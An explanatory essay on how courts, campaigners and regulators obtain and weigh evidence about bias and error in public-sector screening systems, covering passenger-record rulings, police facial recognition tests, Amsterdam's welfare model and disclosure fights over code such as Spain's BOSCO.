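The Court of Justice of the European Union has accepted a screening system despite many known errors. Airlines keep a passenger name record for each booking, which includes the itinerary, contact details and means of payment. Governments compare these records with databases and with criteria meant to pick out possible terrorists and serious criminals. The court has ruled on two such schemes, a planned agreement with Canada and a European law already in force.

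The Court of Justice of the European Union could rule on the EU's planned agreement with Canada on passenger records without a claimant who had suffered harm. Under the agreement, Canada would have analysed the records automatically before passengers arrived. The EU's treaties allow a member state, the European Parliament, the Council or the Commission to ask whether a planned international agreement is compatible with EU law. The Court's *Opinion 1/15 of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2017) explains that this procedure avoids the difficulties that would follow if judges found an agreement unlawful after the EU had concluded it.

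According to Mondaq's *CJEU Has Released Opinion on EU-Canada Passenger Name Record Agreement*, the court required the criteria for that analysis to be specific, reliable and non-discriminatory, and Canada could compare the records only with databases it used against terrorism and serious transnational crime. The EU and Canada had to renegotiate. The word "reliable" suggests that somebody must test the criteria, but the requirement sets no limit on wrong matches.

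The second case concerned a 2016 EU directive that requires member states to screen everyone who flies into or out of the EU. The Ligue des droits humains, a human rights group, challenged the Belgian law implementing it. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022), the judges acknowledged a "fairly substantial" number of false positives. They had to decide whether the directive was suitable for fighting terrorism and serious crime and went no further than strictly necessary. They held that its suitability essentially depended on how well officials checked the automatic matches. With that check, the false positives did not make the system unlawful.

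A count of false positives covers only the people the system flagged, so it cannot show how many dangerous passengers the system missed. The count also depends on the officials who check the matches. If they wrongly clear someone, the statistics will count a correct match as a false positive.

The judges upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objects in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* (2022) that the judges effectively rewrote it. The digital rights group Access Now reports that the ruling limits the databases governments may use and bars self-learning systems from the steps that lead to automated profiling. That ban fits the judges' reliance on human checks, because an official can properly check a match only if she knows which criteria produced it.

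According to Verfassungsblog (2023), governments must write clear rules for the human check to prevent both discrimination and false matches. Data protection officers and national supervisors must have access to the criteria. *Regulating algorithmic discrimination through adjudication*, an article from the University of Groningen, points out that the court saw risks of discrimination in the human check too.

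In *Bridges*, by contrast, the police lost the equality claim even though an officer checked each match. The two rulings are compatible because a human check can reduce the harm from false matches, which matters when judges weigh proportionality, but does not show whether the software makes more mistakes about one group than another.

### Whether people would have done better

A court can judge a tool's error rate more easily if it also knows how often people made mistakes before the tool replaced them. In *Ewert*, the government argued that statistical tests reduce the bias in psychologists' personal judgments. The Supreme Court of Canada replied that if the tests were useful because scientists could validate them, the prison service had all the more reason to validate them. This is a good answer to the claim that the duty did not apply, but it does not establish whether the tests were less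 biased than the psychologists. If they were, Indigenous prisoners could be worse off without the tests.

The reconsiderations in Idaho come closest to comparing officials' budgets with the formula's. They indicate that officials often saw needs the formula had missed. But the officials looked at budgets that participants thought were too low, and probably saw few that were too high. The 62% therefore cannot show whether officials would set better budgets than the formula for everyone.

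In Houston, the natural way to check the software's scores was to compare them with the ratings of principals who watched teachers at work. The teachers alleged that the district made supervisors align their ratings with the scores. The district denied this, and the judge found a genuine dispute about it. If the allegation was true, agreement between the ratings and the scores would be no evidence that the scores were valid.

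For a fair comparison, people and the tool would have to assess the same cases without seeing each other's answers, and someone would then have to establish the correct answers. The benefits agency in the earlier example could do this before launch with a random sample of old claims. It would have to investigate every claim in the sample thoroughly, including those that neither the officials nor the tool had flagged, to find any fraud that both had missed.

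## Evidence from field tests, pilots and outside audits

A sample of old claims can show how a tool would have sorted past cases, but only a trial can show what happens when landlords, officials or crowds encounter it in daily life. Researchers have sent landlords enquiries from invented tenants and put actors in front of police cameras, and the city of Amsterdam used its software to screen real welfare applications for three months. Such tests have led public bodies to replace or abandon software, but have been less effective in court.

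### Invented tenants and real landlords

Landlords in England must check that new tenants have a "right to rent", which depends on their immigration status. The government tested the scheme in the West Midlands from December 2014 and extended it to the whole of England in February 2016. When the scheme was later challenged in court, a landlord who let to someone without this right faced a penalty of up to £3,000, or prison if they knew or had good reason to suspect it. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, feared that landlords worried about penalties would choose tenants with British passports. People rather than software run this scheme, but the charity's claim was a system challenge because it argued that the statute itself was unlawful and no rejected tenant was a claimant.

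To gather evidence, the charity emailed landlords in the names of six invented people, whom the Court of Appeal's *R (Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants) v Home Secretary* (2020) describes:

| Tenant | Typically British name | British citizen | Proof offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peter | Yes | Yes | British passport |
| Harinder | No | Yes | British passport |
| Colin | Yes | Yes | Two other documents |
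| Parimal | No | Yes | Two other documents |
| Ramesh | No | No, but settled in the UK | One Home Office document |
| Mukesh | No | No, with two years' permission to stay | One document |

The charity sent 1,708 enquiries, received 867 responses and compared how the same landlord answered two different tenants. Landlords favoured Harinder over Ramesh by a large, statistically significant margin, but did not significantly favour Peter over Harinder. This suggests that they cared more about the passport than the name. Colin did better than Parimal, but that difference could have been due to chance.

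In 2018 the charity repeated the comparison between Colin and Parimal with 510 more enquiries. Of the 226 landlords who replied positively or neutrally to Colin, 25% rejected or ignored Parimal. Of the 189 who replied positively or neutrally to Parimal, only 8% rejected or ignored Colin. About 57 landlords preferred Colin and about 15 preferred Parimal. If each of these landlords had been equally likely to prefer either man, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 100,000 tests.

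This second test is more convincing because the two men differed only in name, whereas Harinder and Ramesh also differed in the documents they offered to show. The government argued that landlords might have preferred a definite offer of a British passport to a vague "Home Office document", a preference that would not be unlawful.

Even the second test could not show that the scheme caused the preference, because the charity had reported that discrimination was already common among landlords. To isolate the scheme's effect, researchers would have to make the same comparison somewhere without it. If 25% of landlords turned down only Parimal in England and 20% did so in a similar place without the checks, the scheme would account for about five percentage points.

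The Home Office compared the West Midlands pilot area with another area and found no significant difference in tenants' access to housing. But its test was small, and because it compared white and ethnic minority applicants who had the same immigration status, it could not have detected a preference for British passports.

In several surveys, between 42% and 44% of landlords said the checks made them less likely to consider someone without a British passport. A larger government survey found that 25% were unwilling to let to people without one. In two surveys by a landlords' association, however, only 5% or 6% of landlords had refused an application because of the checks.

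### Why proof of discrimination was not enough

In 2019 the High Court held that the scheme breached Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which prohibits discrimination in the enjoyment of other Convention rights. According to Doughty Street Chambers, this was the first time a UK court had found legislation incompatible with Article 14 because of discrimination by private parties rather than the state. The judge also declared that ministers could not lawfully extend the scheme to Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland without evaluating it further. The Court of Appeal reversed both rulings in April 2020.

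Two of the three appeal judges nevertheless accepted that the scheme had increased discrimination. Lord Justice Hickinbottom criticised the small samples, the lack of a control group and the reliance on landlords who had chosen to respond. But almost all the evidence pointed the same way, and he was satisfied that there would have been less discrimination without the scheme.

He then estimated how much this mattered to tenants. He argued that even on the charity's best figures, just over half of landlords did not discriminate, so an affected tenant would on average need no more than twice as long to find a home. The arithmetic is sound if tenants approach landlords at random. A tenant refused by 48% of landlords needs about 1.9 times as many attempts (1 ÷ 0.52), and one refused by 5% needs about 1.05 times as many.

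Hickinbottom regarded the 5% to 6% as the best evidence of actual discrimination. That figure could be too high, because some of those landlords may have lawfully refused people with no right to rent, or too low, because a landlord who ignored Parimal's email would never have received an application to refuse.

The court upheld the scheme mainly because of the *Bibi* test, under which a law fails only if it is bound to operate disproportionately in all or nearly all cases. Landlords could carry out the checks without discriminating, and most did, which Lord Justice Hickinbottom called "a complete answer" to the claim. He would have upheld the scheme anyway, because Parliament had known about the risk, had required a code of practice against discrimination and was entitled to considerable deference on immigration policy. Lord Justice Davis thought the evidence inconclusive and blamed any discrimination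 on the landlords who chose to break the law.

The test enquiries showed how landlords behaved, but the legal test depended on what they were able to do. This reasoning is hard to apply to software. A landlord can decide to obey the Equality Act, whereas a program that rejects Parimal more often than Colin will continue to do so until somebody changes it. The authority running the program also cannot blame the result on anyone else's choice. Test enquiries should therefore carry more weight against a program than they did against the right-to-rent scheme.

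Despite years of evidence from England, the appeal judges also called the declaration about Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland premature, because ministers had not yet decided to extend the scheme.

### Actors in front of police cameras

After *Bridges*, the police forces in London and South Wales commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, to test a newer version of the NeoFace software. Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, reports that 405 people, mostly extras from acting agencies, mingled with the crowds at five real deployments in summer 2022. The laboratory later replayed the video against a watchlist of about 178,000 custody photographs, balanced by sex and by ethnicity (Asian, Black and White). The testers knew who had walked past the cameras, unlike the police when they analysed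 their own alerts in *Bridges*.

The laboratory used a watchlist about 20 times larger than any the police had used, because it wanted enough false alerts to compare groups and false alerts rise roughly in proportion to the size of the watchlist. It then scaled the results down and estimated that, at the software's default threshold of 0.6, there would be one false alert for every 6,000 people with a watchlist of 10,000, and one for every 60,000 with a watchlist of 1,000. The software recognised 89% of the people it was supposed to find.

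Whether the software was biased depended on the threshold. At 0.64 and above, nobody set off a false alert. At 0.6, seven participants did, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant. At 0.58 and 0.56, significantly more Black participants than Asian or White ones set off false alerts. Mansfield therefore recommended a threshold of 0.6 or above where possible.

The laboratory's result is weaker than the "no risk of bias" that ITV News reported in 2023. The police's own summary, *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology*, states only that the differences are not significant at some settings.

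A difference can be large without being statistically significant. Suppose four of the seven people who set off false alerts at the 0.6 threshold had been Black. The false alert rate would then have been 3.6% for Black participants (4 of 111) and 1.1% for Asian and White participants combined (3 of 268). The first rate is about three times the second, but with only seven people setting off false alerts, the difference would not have been statistically significant. The better argument for the 0.6 threshold is that false alerts are rare for everyone at that setting.

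A threshold that is safe for one program may also be wrong for another, because each program calculates its scores differently. According to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial*, campaigners pointed out that Essex Police had promised to use a threshold of "0.6 or above". That figure came from the tests of NeoFace, but Essex used software from another company, Corsight. The laboratory has since tested the Corsight program, and *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition* reports results at three thresholds. The differences between groups were not significant at two of them.

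### Wrong matches in the national police database

British police also use facial recognition after a crime, to compare a picture of an unknown person with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. They run around 25,000 such searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). Tests of the database's Cognitec software, published in December 2025, found large differences between groups.

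In the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the testers used photographs of 401 of the people recruited in 2022 and a database of about 180,000 custody images. They ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who were not. In a search of the second kind, anyone the software suggests is a false match. The last four columns show how often it made at least one such suggestion:

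| Threshold | Found the right person | False match, all searches | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% |

At 0.80, the average for Black people combined a rate of 9.9% for women with a rate of 0.4% for men, so a test by ethnicity alone would not have shown who was most affected.

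The software may wrongly suggest someone whose old custody photograph is in the database as a suspect, so a false match puts those people at risk, not the person in the searched picture. The laboratory estimated who would be wrongly matched if each group's share of police searches equalled its share of arrests. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would account for 9% of the wrong top matches, although they made up about 1% of the arrests. White men would account for 29% of the wrong top matches and 69% of the arrests. The test database contained equal numbers from each group, unlike the real one, so these figures do not show whom the police have mismatched.

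The laboratory did not say which threshold the police use, but the Home Office says that at that threshold the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches. In the test, the software reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below, where the differences between groups were substantial. The real database is also about 100 times larger than the test database, which gives the software many more chances of a false match.

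The Home Office stresses that a trained operator and an investigator check every match, and that nobody makes a decision based on the software alone. The laboratory did not test those checks. The APCC (2025), which represents police and crime commissioners, acknowledged that there was no evidence of harm in any individual case but said this was "more by luck than design".

Police forces had chosen between these settings. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully lobbied to use a version known to be biased, because a more accurate one produced fewer potential suspects. The table shows the trade-off they faced. Because the equality duty is a duty of process, it gives little help to someone who objects to such a choice.

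The results also took a long time to reach the public. The Home Office commissioned the testing in winter 2023, more than three years after *Bridges*. According to *Police*, Parallel Parliament's record of ministers' statements, ministers first learned of the bias in October 2024, and the final report is dated April 2025. The data protection regulator said on 5 December 2025 that it had heard about the bias only a week earlier (ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report*). Claimants can't use a test they don't know about, and for over a year after ministers learned of the bias, nobody outside government could have cited this one.

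The government bought a new algorithm in response, without a court order, and asked the police inspectorate to investigate. It says the new algorithm can run without significant differences between groups. The National Physical Laboratory also tested software from another company, Idemia, before the Home Office introduced it in a planned national matching service (*Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm*, 2025).

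### Thompson and Carlo against the Metropolitan Police

Edward Bridges won his case although nobody had misidentified him. In February 2024 a police camera near London Bridge wrongly matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, to a picture of his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers stopped Thompson, asked him to prove who he was and threatened him with arrest when he refused to give fingerprints. He sued together with Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, but lost.

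The 2023 laboratory test could not have predicted this mistake because it did not cover Thompson's situation, in which his brother was on the watchlist but he was not. The test participants included identical twins, whose photographs scored between 0.7 and 0.8 against each other, well above the usual threshold. The live system never confused them, but both were on the test watchlist, so each could match their own picture.

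In *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), Thompson and Carlo argued that the Metropolitan Police's revised policy left officers too much choice about where to use the cameras and whom to look for. They did not claim that the policy was disproportionate or that the police had breached the equality duty. Thompson's own experience had little bearing on the legal question, because the claim concerned only the revised policy, which the police adopted in September 2024, seven months after officers stopped him. Two High Court judges dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026.

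The text of the policy was the main evidence. The policy allowed facial recognition only at crime or missing-person hotspots, for protective security operations, or where intelligence indicated that a wanted person was likely to be present. It also set criteria for watchlists and required senior officers to authorise each deployment. The judges concluded that these rules corrected the defects found in *Bridges*.

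The judges accepted that Carlo had observed many deployments but found that she mostly offered opinions, so they excluded or gave no weight to large parts of her statements. They also refused to admit expert reports by Professor Utley on how much of London the policy covered and how well the technology worked, because the case was about whether the policy was lawful.

Excluding evidence of effectiveness made sense, since the claimants had not challenged proportionality. The decision on geographic evidence is more debatable. If almost every busy street qualified as a hotspot, the rule would do little to limit officers, and a map could help show that. The judges answered that a power is not arbitrary simply because it is broad, and they accepted police evidence that many busy places did not qualify.

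The judgment described the risk of racial discrimination as "no more than faintly asserted", according to Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*. Page (2026) argues in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the narrow claim left significant questions unanswered. The ruling does not establish that the software is fair, because nobody asked the judges to decide that. Starkey (2026) reported in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition*, on the day of the judgment, that the case was set to go to appeal.

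### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair welfare model

Amsterdam tested its system more thoroughly than any authority in these court cases, then stopped using it. Smart Check scored welfare applications to decide which ones an investigator should examine. The investigator could demand bank statements, summon the applicant to a meeting or visit their home. The system used 15 pieces of information about each applicant, excluding nationality, sex and ethnic background. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the project. The city gave the journalists its code, but privacy law prevented it from sharing its data, so the city ran the journalists' tests for them.

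The city first ran the model on applications from 2021 and 2022. Staff investigated the ones it flagged, without any consequences for the applicants. The figures that Lighthouse Reports published for the original model correspond to these numbers per 1,000 applicants in each group:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Needed no investigation | 530 | 403 |
| Wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 |
| Correctly flagged | 209 | 354 |
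| Wrong flags as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrong flags as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on the first two percentages and against Dutch applicants on the third. Amsterdam chose the first because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This measure understated the gap for applicants who needed no investigation. By this measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% worse off, but those who needed no investigation were 70% more likely to be flagged than Dutch applicants who needed none.

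Choosing a different measure would not have removed the conflict. Suppose the city had adjusted the model so that, in each group, it flagged 30% of the people who needed no investigation and 60% of those who did. About 36% of the flags on Dutch applicants would still be wrong, compared with 25% of those on non-Dutch applicants, because a smaller share of Dutch applicants needed investigation. These shares were also uncertain, since the city admitted that its staff's judgments about what needed investigation were partly subjective.

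The city tried to correct the bias by reweighting the past cases from which the model learned. Suppose staff had labelled 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 40 of 100 Western applicants as worth investigating. The developers could count each of the 60 labelled non-Western applicants as five-sixths of a case and each of the other 40 as one and a quarter, so that both sets counted as 50. Swapping the weights would do the same for Western applicants, and the model would no longer learn that non-Western applicants were more suspicious. When the city tested the reweighted model on the same earlier applications, the difference in wrong flags between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared.

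From June to August 2023, Smart Check screened all new applications, and its flags now had real consequences. The City of Amsterdam had stated in its public algorithm register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost every sensitive characteristic. In the pilot, the model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer. It was barely better than staff at identifying applications that needed investigation.

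The extra investigations probably happened because the model's threshold was too low. More than half of the past cases in its training data were labelled as worth investigating, but staff had normally flagged only about 7% of people on welfare. The model had therefore learned from a group with a far higher share of suspicious cases than the one it would screen. Lighthouse Reports found the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

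The city shelved Smart Check in November 2023, though no claimant or court forced it to. It had said in advance what the model was supposed to achieve, and the pilot showed that the model had not achieved it. An account of the same investigation published by the Pulitzer Center says the city had followed emerging best practice and spent a great deal of time and money on the project.

If somebody had sued in May 2023, the earlier test results would have been good evidence for the city. A judge would have seen a careful study showing that the developers had found the bias and largely removed it. The live results three months later contradicted that conclusion. A favourable test before launch is weaker evidence than it appears, especially if the developers adjusted the model on the same cases they used to check it.

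### Reading a French risk score from its code

France's family benefits agency, CNAF, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its risk model for bias. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, did part of such an audit from outside. It obtained the source code of two earlier versions of the model and published an analysis in November 2023. The code contained the variables and their weights, so the group could calculate scores for invented households. Low income, unemployment and living in a poor neighbourhood all raised the score. In October 2024 the group and 14 other organisations, including Amnesty International France, challenged the scoring before the Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court.

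A model's code is good evidence of how the model treats a particular fact about someone. If the code adds ten points for being a single parent, anyone who reads it can see, without data on real cases, that single parents score higher than otherwise identical people. The agency then has to justify that choice. The SyRI claimants could not make this argument because the State had not disclosed the system's indicators or their weights.

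Code alone does not show how often the model is wrong, which depends on how many single parents score above the threshold and how many of those were overpaid. A model may also disadvantage single parents even if single parenthood is not one of its inputs, for example by adding points for frequent changes in income. The agency could also answer that it has since replaced the versions the group analysed, so a claimant needs the current code or evidence that little has changed.

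### Choosing a test before launch

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open | Available before launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test enquiries | Whether matched applicants get different answers | Whether the scheme caused the difference, unless there is a comparison area | For software, yes; for a scheme run by people, only in a trial area |
| Laboratory test | Error rates for known people at each threshold | How staff respond to the results | Yes |
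| Trial run without consequences | Errors on real and recent cases | Whether results will hold for new applicants | Yes |
| Live pilot | How the tool and staff perform together | What staff would have done alone, unless they keep some cases | Before full use, but at some people's expense |
| Code audit | Which facts change a score, and by how much | How often the score is wrong | Yes, with access to the code |

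An outsider can send test enquiries to landlords without anyone's permission, but getting the other kinds of evidence usually requires the authority's cooperation, a published report or a legal right to information.

In Amsterdam's pilot, Smart Check screened every new application, so the city could no longer compare the model's screening with that of its staff over the same period. The city could easily have avoided this by randomly sending half of the applications to staff. It could then have seen whether the new biases came from the model or from a change in who was applying.

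The size of a test also affects which disparities it can detect. In the earlier benefits example, the tool wrongly flags 11% of honest minority claimants and 1% of other honest claimants. A test on roughly 100 honest people from each group would usually reveal a gap this large. If the rates were 2% and 1%, the agency would need well over 2,000 from each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. An agency that tests 100 people from each group and reports no significant bias has ruled out only the largest disparities.

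## How claimants obtain evidence and who must prove what

Most tests of an algorithm need software or records that only the authority or its supplier holds. A claimant who cannot get them may lose a system challenge even if the system is unfair. In an English judicial review, the claimant normally has to prove the facts she relies on, so if the judge remains unsure, the authority wins.

The benefits tool in the earlier example wrongly flags 11% of honest minority claimants and about 1% of other honest claimants. Suppose a charity hears from 40 wrongly flagged people, 22 of whom belong to the minority. This roughly matches the minority's share of all wrong flags (1,100 of 1,990). But the agency can reply that the charity sees so many minority cases because it works mainly with minority clients, and the charity cannot refute this without knowing how many people in each group the tool screened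 and flagged. The agency could settle the question from its own files in an afternoon if it records ethnicity and has investigated the flags.

### What English procedure gives a claimant

Judicial review works best when the two sides agree on the facts and disagree about the law. Both sides rely on written statements. Sales explains that judges admit expert evidence only when they reasonably need it to decide an issue, and allow cross-examination only exceptionally. They also rarely order a public body to hand over documents. If a claimant wants documents to contradict the public body's evidence, judges usually refuse unless they already have some reason to think that evidence is inaccurate. A claimant who has never seen the software will struggle to provide such a reason.

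Claimants depend instead on the duty of candour, which requires a public authority to give the court a full account of the relevant facts, including those that damage its case. An authority that fails to do so may have to pay costs. Sales (2024), in *Judicial Review Methodology in the Automated State*, adds that judges may draw inferences against it. The duty works well when an official knows the answer, such as why she refused someone a licence, but less well when nobody has investigated. South Wales Police could have told the court everything they knew about their facial recognition software without revealing whether it was biased, because they had never properly tested it.

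A claimant must also apply promptly, and no later than three months after the grounds for her claim first arose, although a judge can extend this limit. She must then show an arguable case to get the court's permission to continue.

Judges have disagreed about whether the duty of candour helps a claimant before a judge grants permission for the claim. In a 2022 case, the High Court accepted government guidance that the duty already applies to the letters the parties exchange before a claim. A year later, in a case brought by British Gas, it said that the duty usually begins when permission is granted. On the second view, a claimant may be unable to get the evidence she needs for permission until she already has it.

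### Two Home Office tools

People can ask for information without suing, but the answers may arrive after the three-month limit has passed. The Home Office uses a triage tool to help decide which planned marriages and civil partnerships to investigate as possible shams. An article published by Legal Action Group describes efforts by the Public Law Project, a legal charity, to find out how the tool worked.

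The charity sent and pursued freedom of information requests from 2020 to 2022. An equality impact assessment showed that the tool used eight criteria, but the Home Office had blacked out all but two, the couple's age difference and their shared travel arrangements. The assessment also suggested that staff did not review every "red" referral before an investigation began.

In February 2021 the charity made another request to the Home Office, and later asked for an internal review of how it had been handled. The Home Office took nearly eight months to respond to the review request, more than twice the time limit for a claim. It then disclosed that the tool was a random forest, a machine-learning model that combines the results of many decision trees, and that officials were still concerned about bias in its historical training data.

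When the charity wrote to the Home Office in early 2023 to prepare a possible claim, it learned that the tool now used six criteria and that staff had reviewed every red referral since at least the end of 2021. A claim filed in 2022 about the lack of human review would therefore have challenged a practice that had already ended. The couples were even less likely to discover this, since people in their position may receive only a letter about an investigation, with no mention of an algorithm.

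Those letters in 2023 produced useful facts before any claim began, which is a good reason to apply the duty of candour at that stage. But a claimant also needs to know when the authority changes the tool, because otherwise her evidence may describe a version that no longer exists.

The Home Office's visa-streaming tool gave entry visa applications a risk rating that, according to Sales, significantly affected their outcome. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, the charity behind the right-to-rent case, challenged the tool, and the Home Office withdrew it in 2020 before a court could rule.

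The charity got rid of the tool without having to prove at a hearing that it discriminated. But there was no judgment, so later claimants cannot rely on a ruling about the tool's legality or what the Home Office had to disclose. The government also remained free to design a replacement. A public body that expects to lose can avoid an unwelcome precedent by withdrawing a doubtful tool, though this is still better for applicants than defending the tool for years.

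### A model that nobody outside could run

Drug companies have had more success getting access to the calculations behind a decision. The National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence (NICE), as it was then called, advised the National Health Service on which treatments were worth their cost. It relied on economic models that estimated the cost per quality-adjusted life year, a measure that combines how long and how well a patient lives. According to the High Court's judgment in *Servier Laboratories Ltd v National Institute for Health & Clinical Excellence* (2009), the general threshold for an acceptable cost was about £20,000, and NICE did not normally recommend treatments above about £30,000.

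Eisai, which made a drug for Alzheimer's disease, received only a read-only copy of the model that NICE had used to assess the drug, so it could see the calculation but could not change the assumptions and run it again. Suppose a model estimates the cost at £34,000 on the assumption that a drug stops working after one year. A company with a working copy could change that to two years and, if the cost fell to £22,000, show that the assumption may decide the case. A company with a read-only copy could say that the assumption is wrong but might be unable to show how much it matters.

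The Court of Appeal ruled for Eisai in 2008. As Legal Action Group's *R (Eisai Ltd) v NICE* explains, the court held that fairness required a working copy of the model because it was central to the assessment and the company might be able to find faults in it. The court gave little weight to the extra time and cost. PharmaTimes' *NICE Aricept court ruling* reports that Eisai and the other organisations NICE had consulted had 42 days to study the model and comment. According to Scrip's *UK Law Lords refuse NICE appeal in Eisai case*, NICE then accepted that it had to release working models to such organisations on request.

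A working copy of the benefits tool would be equally useful, because an expert could test it on invented cases before launch. But the Eisai ruling does not entitle every claimant to a copy. Eisai had a right to a fair consultation, and people whom an agency plans to screen often have no right to be consulted.

*Servier* concerned a third party's secrets. NICE had assessed osteoporosis drugs with a model containing algorithms that predicted fractures from facts such as a woman's age, bone density and smoking. Professor John Kanis owned the algorithms and had supplied them on condition that they stay confidential. Even the NICE committee that assessed the drugs had not seen the model. The model's developer said that hiding the equations would not protect them, because an expert could work them out from the results.

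The High Court held that NICE could not simply break its promise of confidentiality, but that it should make such promises only exceptionally and must then take all reasonable steps to get permission to disclose the information. Kanis had offered to meet NICE's chief executive to discuss terms. Instead of arranging a meeting, the chief executive sent a letter with his own telephone number, and the letter took almost two months to reach Kanis. The judge thought NICE should have met Kanis and suggested that named people at each organisation see the data under a promise of secrecy. Kanis told the court that he would have agreed to such terms. Servier won on this point.

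The same reasoning could help someone who challenges a tool that an authority has bought, because the authority should at least make a serious request for the supplier's permission. It would help less if the supplier refused, because the judge accepted that NICE could have argued that the promise had to prevail if Kanis had still been unwilling. An authority can avoid this problem by requiring access for independent testing in the contract, while the supplier still wants the sale.

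### Seven years for the BOSCO code

Spanish electricity suppliers use a government program called BOSCO to check whether a customer qualifies for a discount meant for vulnerable households. Errors in its configuration affected thousands of vulnerable people. Civio, a foundation that campaigns for open government, asked for the source code and complained to Spain's transparency council in November 2018. The council ordered the ministry to release the technical specification and test results, but not the code.

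Two courts upheld that refusal. Spain's Supreme Court reversed it on 11 September 2025 and held that Civio should have the code (Tribunal Supremo, *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025*). It described access to public information as a constitutional right that people can enforce against the administration (Tribunal Supremo).

The government had relied partly on intellectual property, which Civio's *Transparency of public-sector algorithms at stake* (2025) called an excuse. It also cited security risks. A senior official from the unit that ran BOSCO reported that attackers could study the code, find an unknown flaw and use it to steal data about applicants, such as whether they had a disability or were victims of gender-based violence. They might also reach tax and social security records.

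The appeal court had found this report conclusive and said that Civio could have offered technical evidence of its own. Civio could have called an expert on software security in general, but that expert could not have examined BOSCO for flaws while the ministry withheld the code.

The government's lawyer also argued that BOSCO was merely a tool within an administrative procedure, and that courts could still review the resulting decisions. This is true, but an appeal by one household does not reveal whether the program misapplies the rules to thousands of others. As a fallback, Civio had asked for only the part of the code that made the decision, to check whether it contained the conditions set by law. This narrower request would presumably have left out most of the code that an attacker could use to reach other databases.

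The ruling was about access to information, not whether BOSCO's decisions were lawful. This is an advantage for a future system challenge because Civio did not have to prove that the program was unlawful to get the code. It could gather evidence before deciding whether it had a claim.

### Secrecy and partial disclosure

Whether disclosure would help people cheat depends on the facts the tool uses. A couple planning a sham marriage could book a holiday together if they knew the Home Office looked at shared travel, but they could not change the difference in their ages. BOSCO, unlike SyRI, offers little to exploit because the law already sets out publicly who qualifies.

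Trade secrets need protection mainly from competitors, and security details from attackers, so neither rules out showing code to a few people who promise to keep it secret. Courts can choose between several arrangements:

| Arrangement | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality ring | Only named lawyers and experts see the material | The claimant and the public cannot check it |
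| Independent expert | One specialist examines the system and reports to the court | The result depends on what the court asks the expert to test |
| Agreed statement | Both sides settle a description of how the system works | It can cover only what the authority knows and is willing to accept |

Sales points out that courts already use confidentiality rings in disputes about intellectual property and competition. A ring that excludes the claimant would be a serious drawback if she were challenging a decision about herself, because she might be the only person able to spot a mistake in her file. Her exclusion matters less in a challenge to a whole system, where the main evidence may be error rates that her expert can assess without her. Even then, the judge may be unable to explain fully to the public why the claim succeeded or failed.

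A claimant often does not need the code. If the benefits agency disclosed how many honest people its tool flagged in each group, she would have her best evidence, and fraudsters or rival software companies would learn very little. Access to the code does not guarantee an answer, as the teachers' expert found in Houston.

### What Lord Sales would change

In his November 2025 lecture to government lawyers, Sales proposed several changes to how courts handle such cases. He would apply the duty of candour before a claim begins, because claimants need information to show that they have an arguable case. He would also have judges be more willing to extend the three-month limit when a system is opaque. In his view, they should admit more expert evidence and may have to let each side question the other's experts. An existing rule could help, since a court has already suggested that experts may give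 evidence when a claimant alleges a serious technical error in an authority's reasoning.

These changes would make litigation slower and more expensive, as Sales acknowledges. With a longer time limit, an authority may also have come to depend on a tool by the time someone sues. But a strict deadline pushes claimants to sue before they know whether they have a good case. Someone who sues before launch will have to rely mainly on documents written during development, such as test reports and training manuals. Sales expects such documents to become more important in all challenges to automated systems.

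He also suggests using the *Tameside* duty, named after a House of Lords case from the 1970s. It requires a decision-maker to take reasonable steps to find the information relevant to a decision. An authority would therefore have to take reasonable steps to examine an algorithm's risk of bias before choosing to use it. The public sector equality duty already led to a similar result in *Bridges*, but it covers only certain characteristics, such as race and sex. *Tameside* could in principle also cover a tool that makes more mistakes about people in poor neighbourhoods. But it is weaker in that judges usually let the authority decide how much to investigate, unless its choice is irrational.

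His most important proposal is that, if there are signs of a systemic fault, the court could require the authority to explain how the system works and what results it produces beyond the claimant's own case. He compares this with a Privy Council case in which a campaign group lost an argument about legal costs because it had not disclosed who might be able to fund it, information that the group had and the other side did not.

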